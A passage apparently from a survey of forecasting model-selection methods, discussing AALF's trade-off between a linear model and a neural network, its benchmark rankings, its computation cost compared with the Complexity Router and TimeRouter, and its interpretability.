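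| KDD Cup, air quality | 255 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Solar power | 137 | 0.220 | 0.193 |

With *p* = 0.5, AALF ranked significantly above two established selection methods, one of them based on the arbitrated ensembles described earlier. Only a method based on regions of competence ranked higher, and it used the network much more often on most datasets. With *p* = 0.6 or 0.7, AALF did about as well as those two methods, and with *p* above 0.8 it did worse than all competing selectors. The results therefore support using the linear model for somewhat more than half of the forecasts, well short of "almost always". An earlier version of the paper made stronger claims for high values of *p*.

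The rankings count every series equally, and 84% of the series are from the weather dataset, where the best network's error is only 1% lower than the linear model's. They are a poor guide for data such as electricity demand, where the network's error is 27% lower, so giving it up would lose more accuracy.

### What has to run before the choice

The Complexity Router runs only the model it chooses, so it can save computation. AALF needs forecasts from both of its models before it can choose, just as TimeRouter, described in the previous section, needs forecasts from all four of its models. AALF therefore uses more computation than always using the network.

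Leaving the network's forecast out of AALF's inputs would fix this, but would probably make the selector much less accurate. In the earlier version of the paper, the difference between the two forecasts was by far the most important input, which makes sense because the choice matters more when the forecasts are further apart. Similarly, the scorer for Chronos-2 rollouts gained little until it could compare the candidates. A selector that uses only the history needs little compute because it does without this information, but the lack of it may be one reason the Complexity Router recovers so little of its headroom.

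AALF's forecasts are also less transparent than the share produced by the linear model suggests. A user can check how the linear model produced a number, but a separate classifier, which takes the network's forecast as an input, chose that model. Ismail and colleagues address this with a version of their system in which the part that assigns cases to models is also interpretable.
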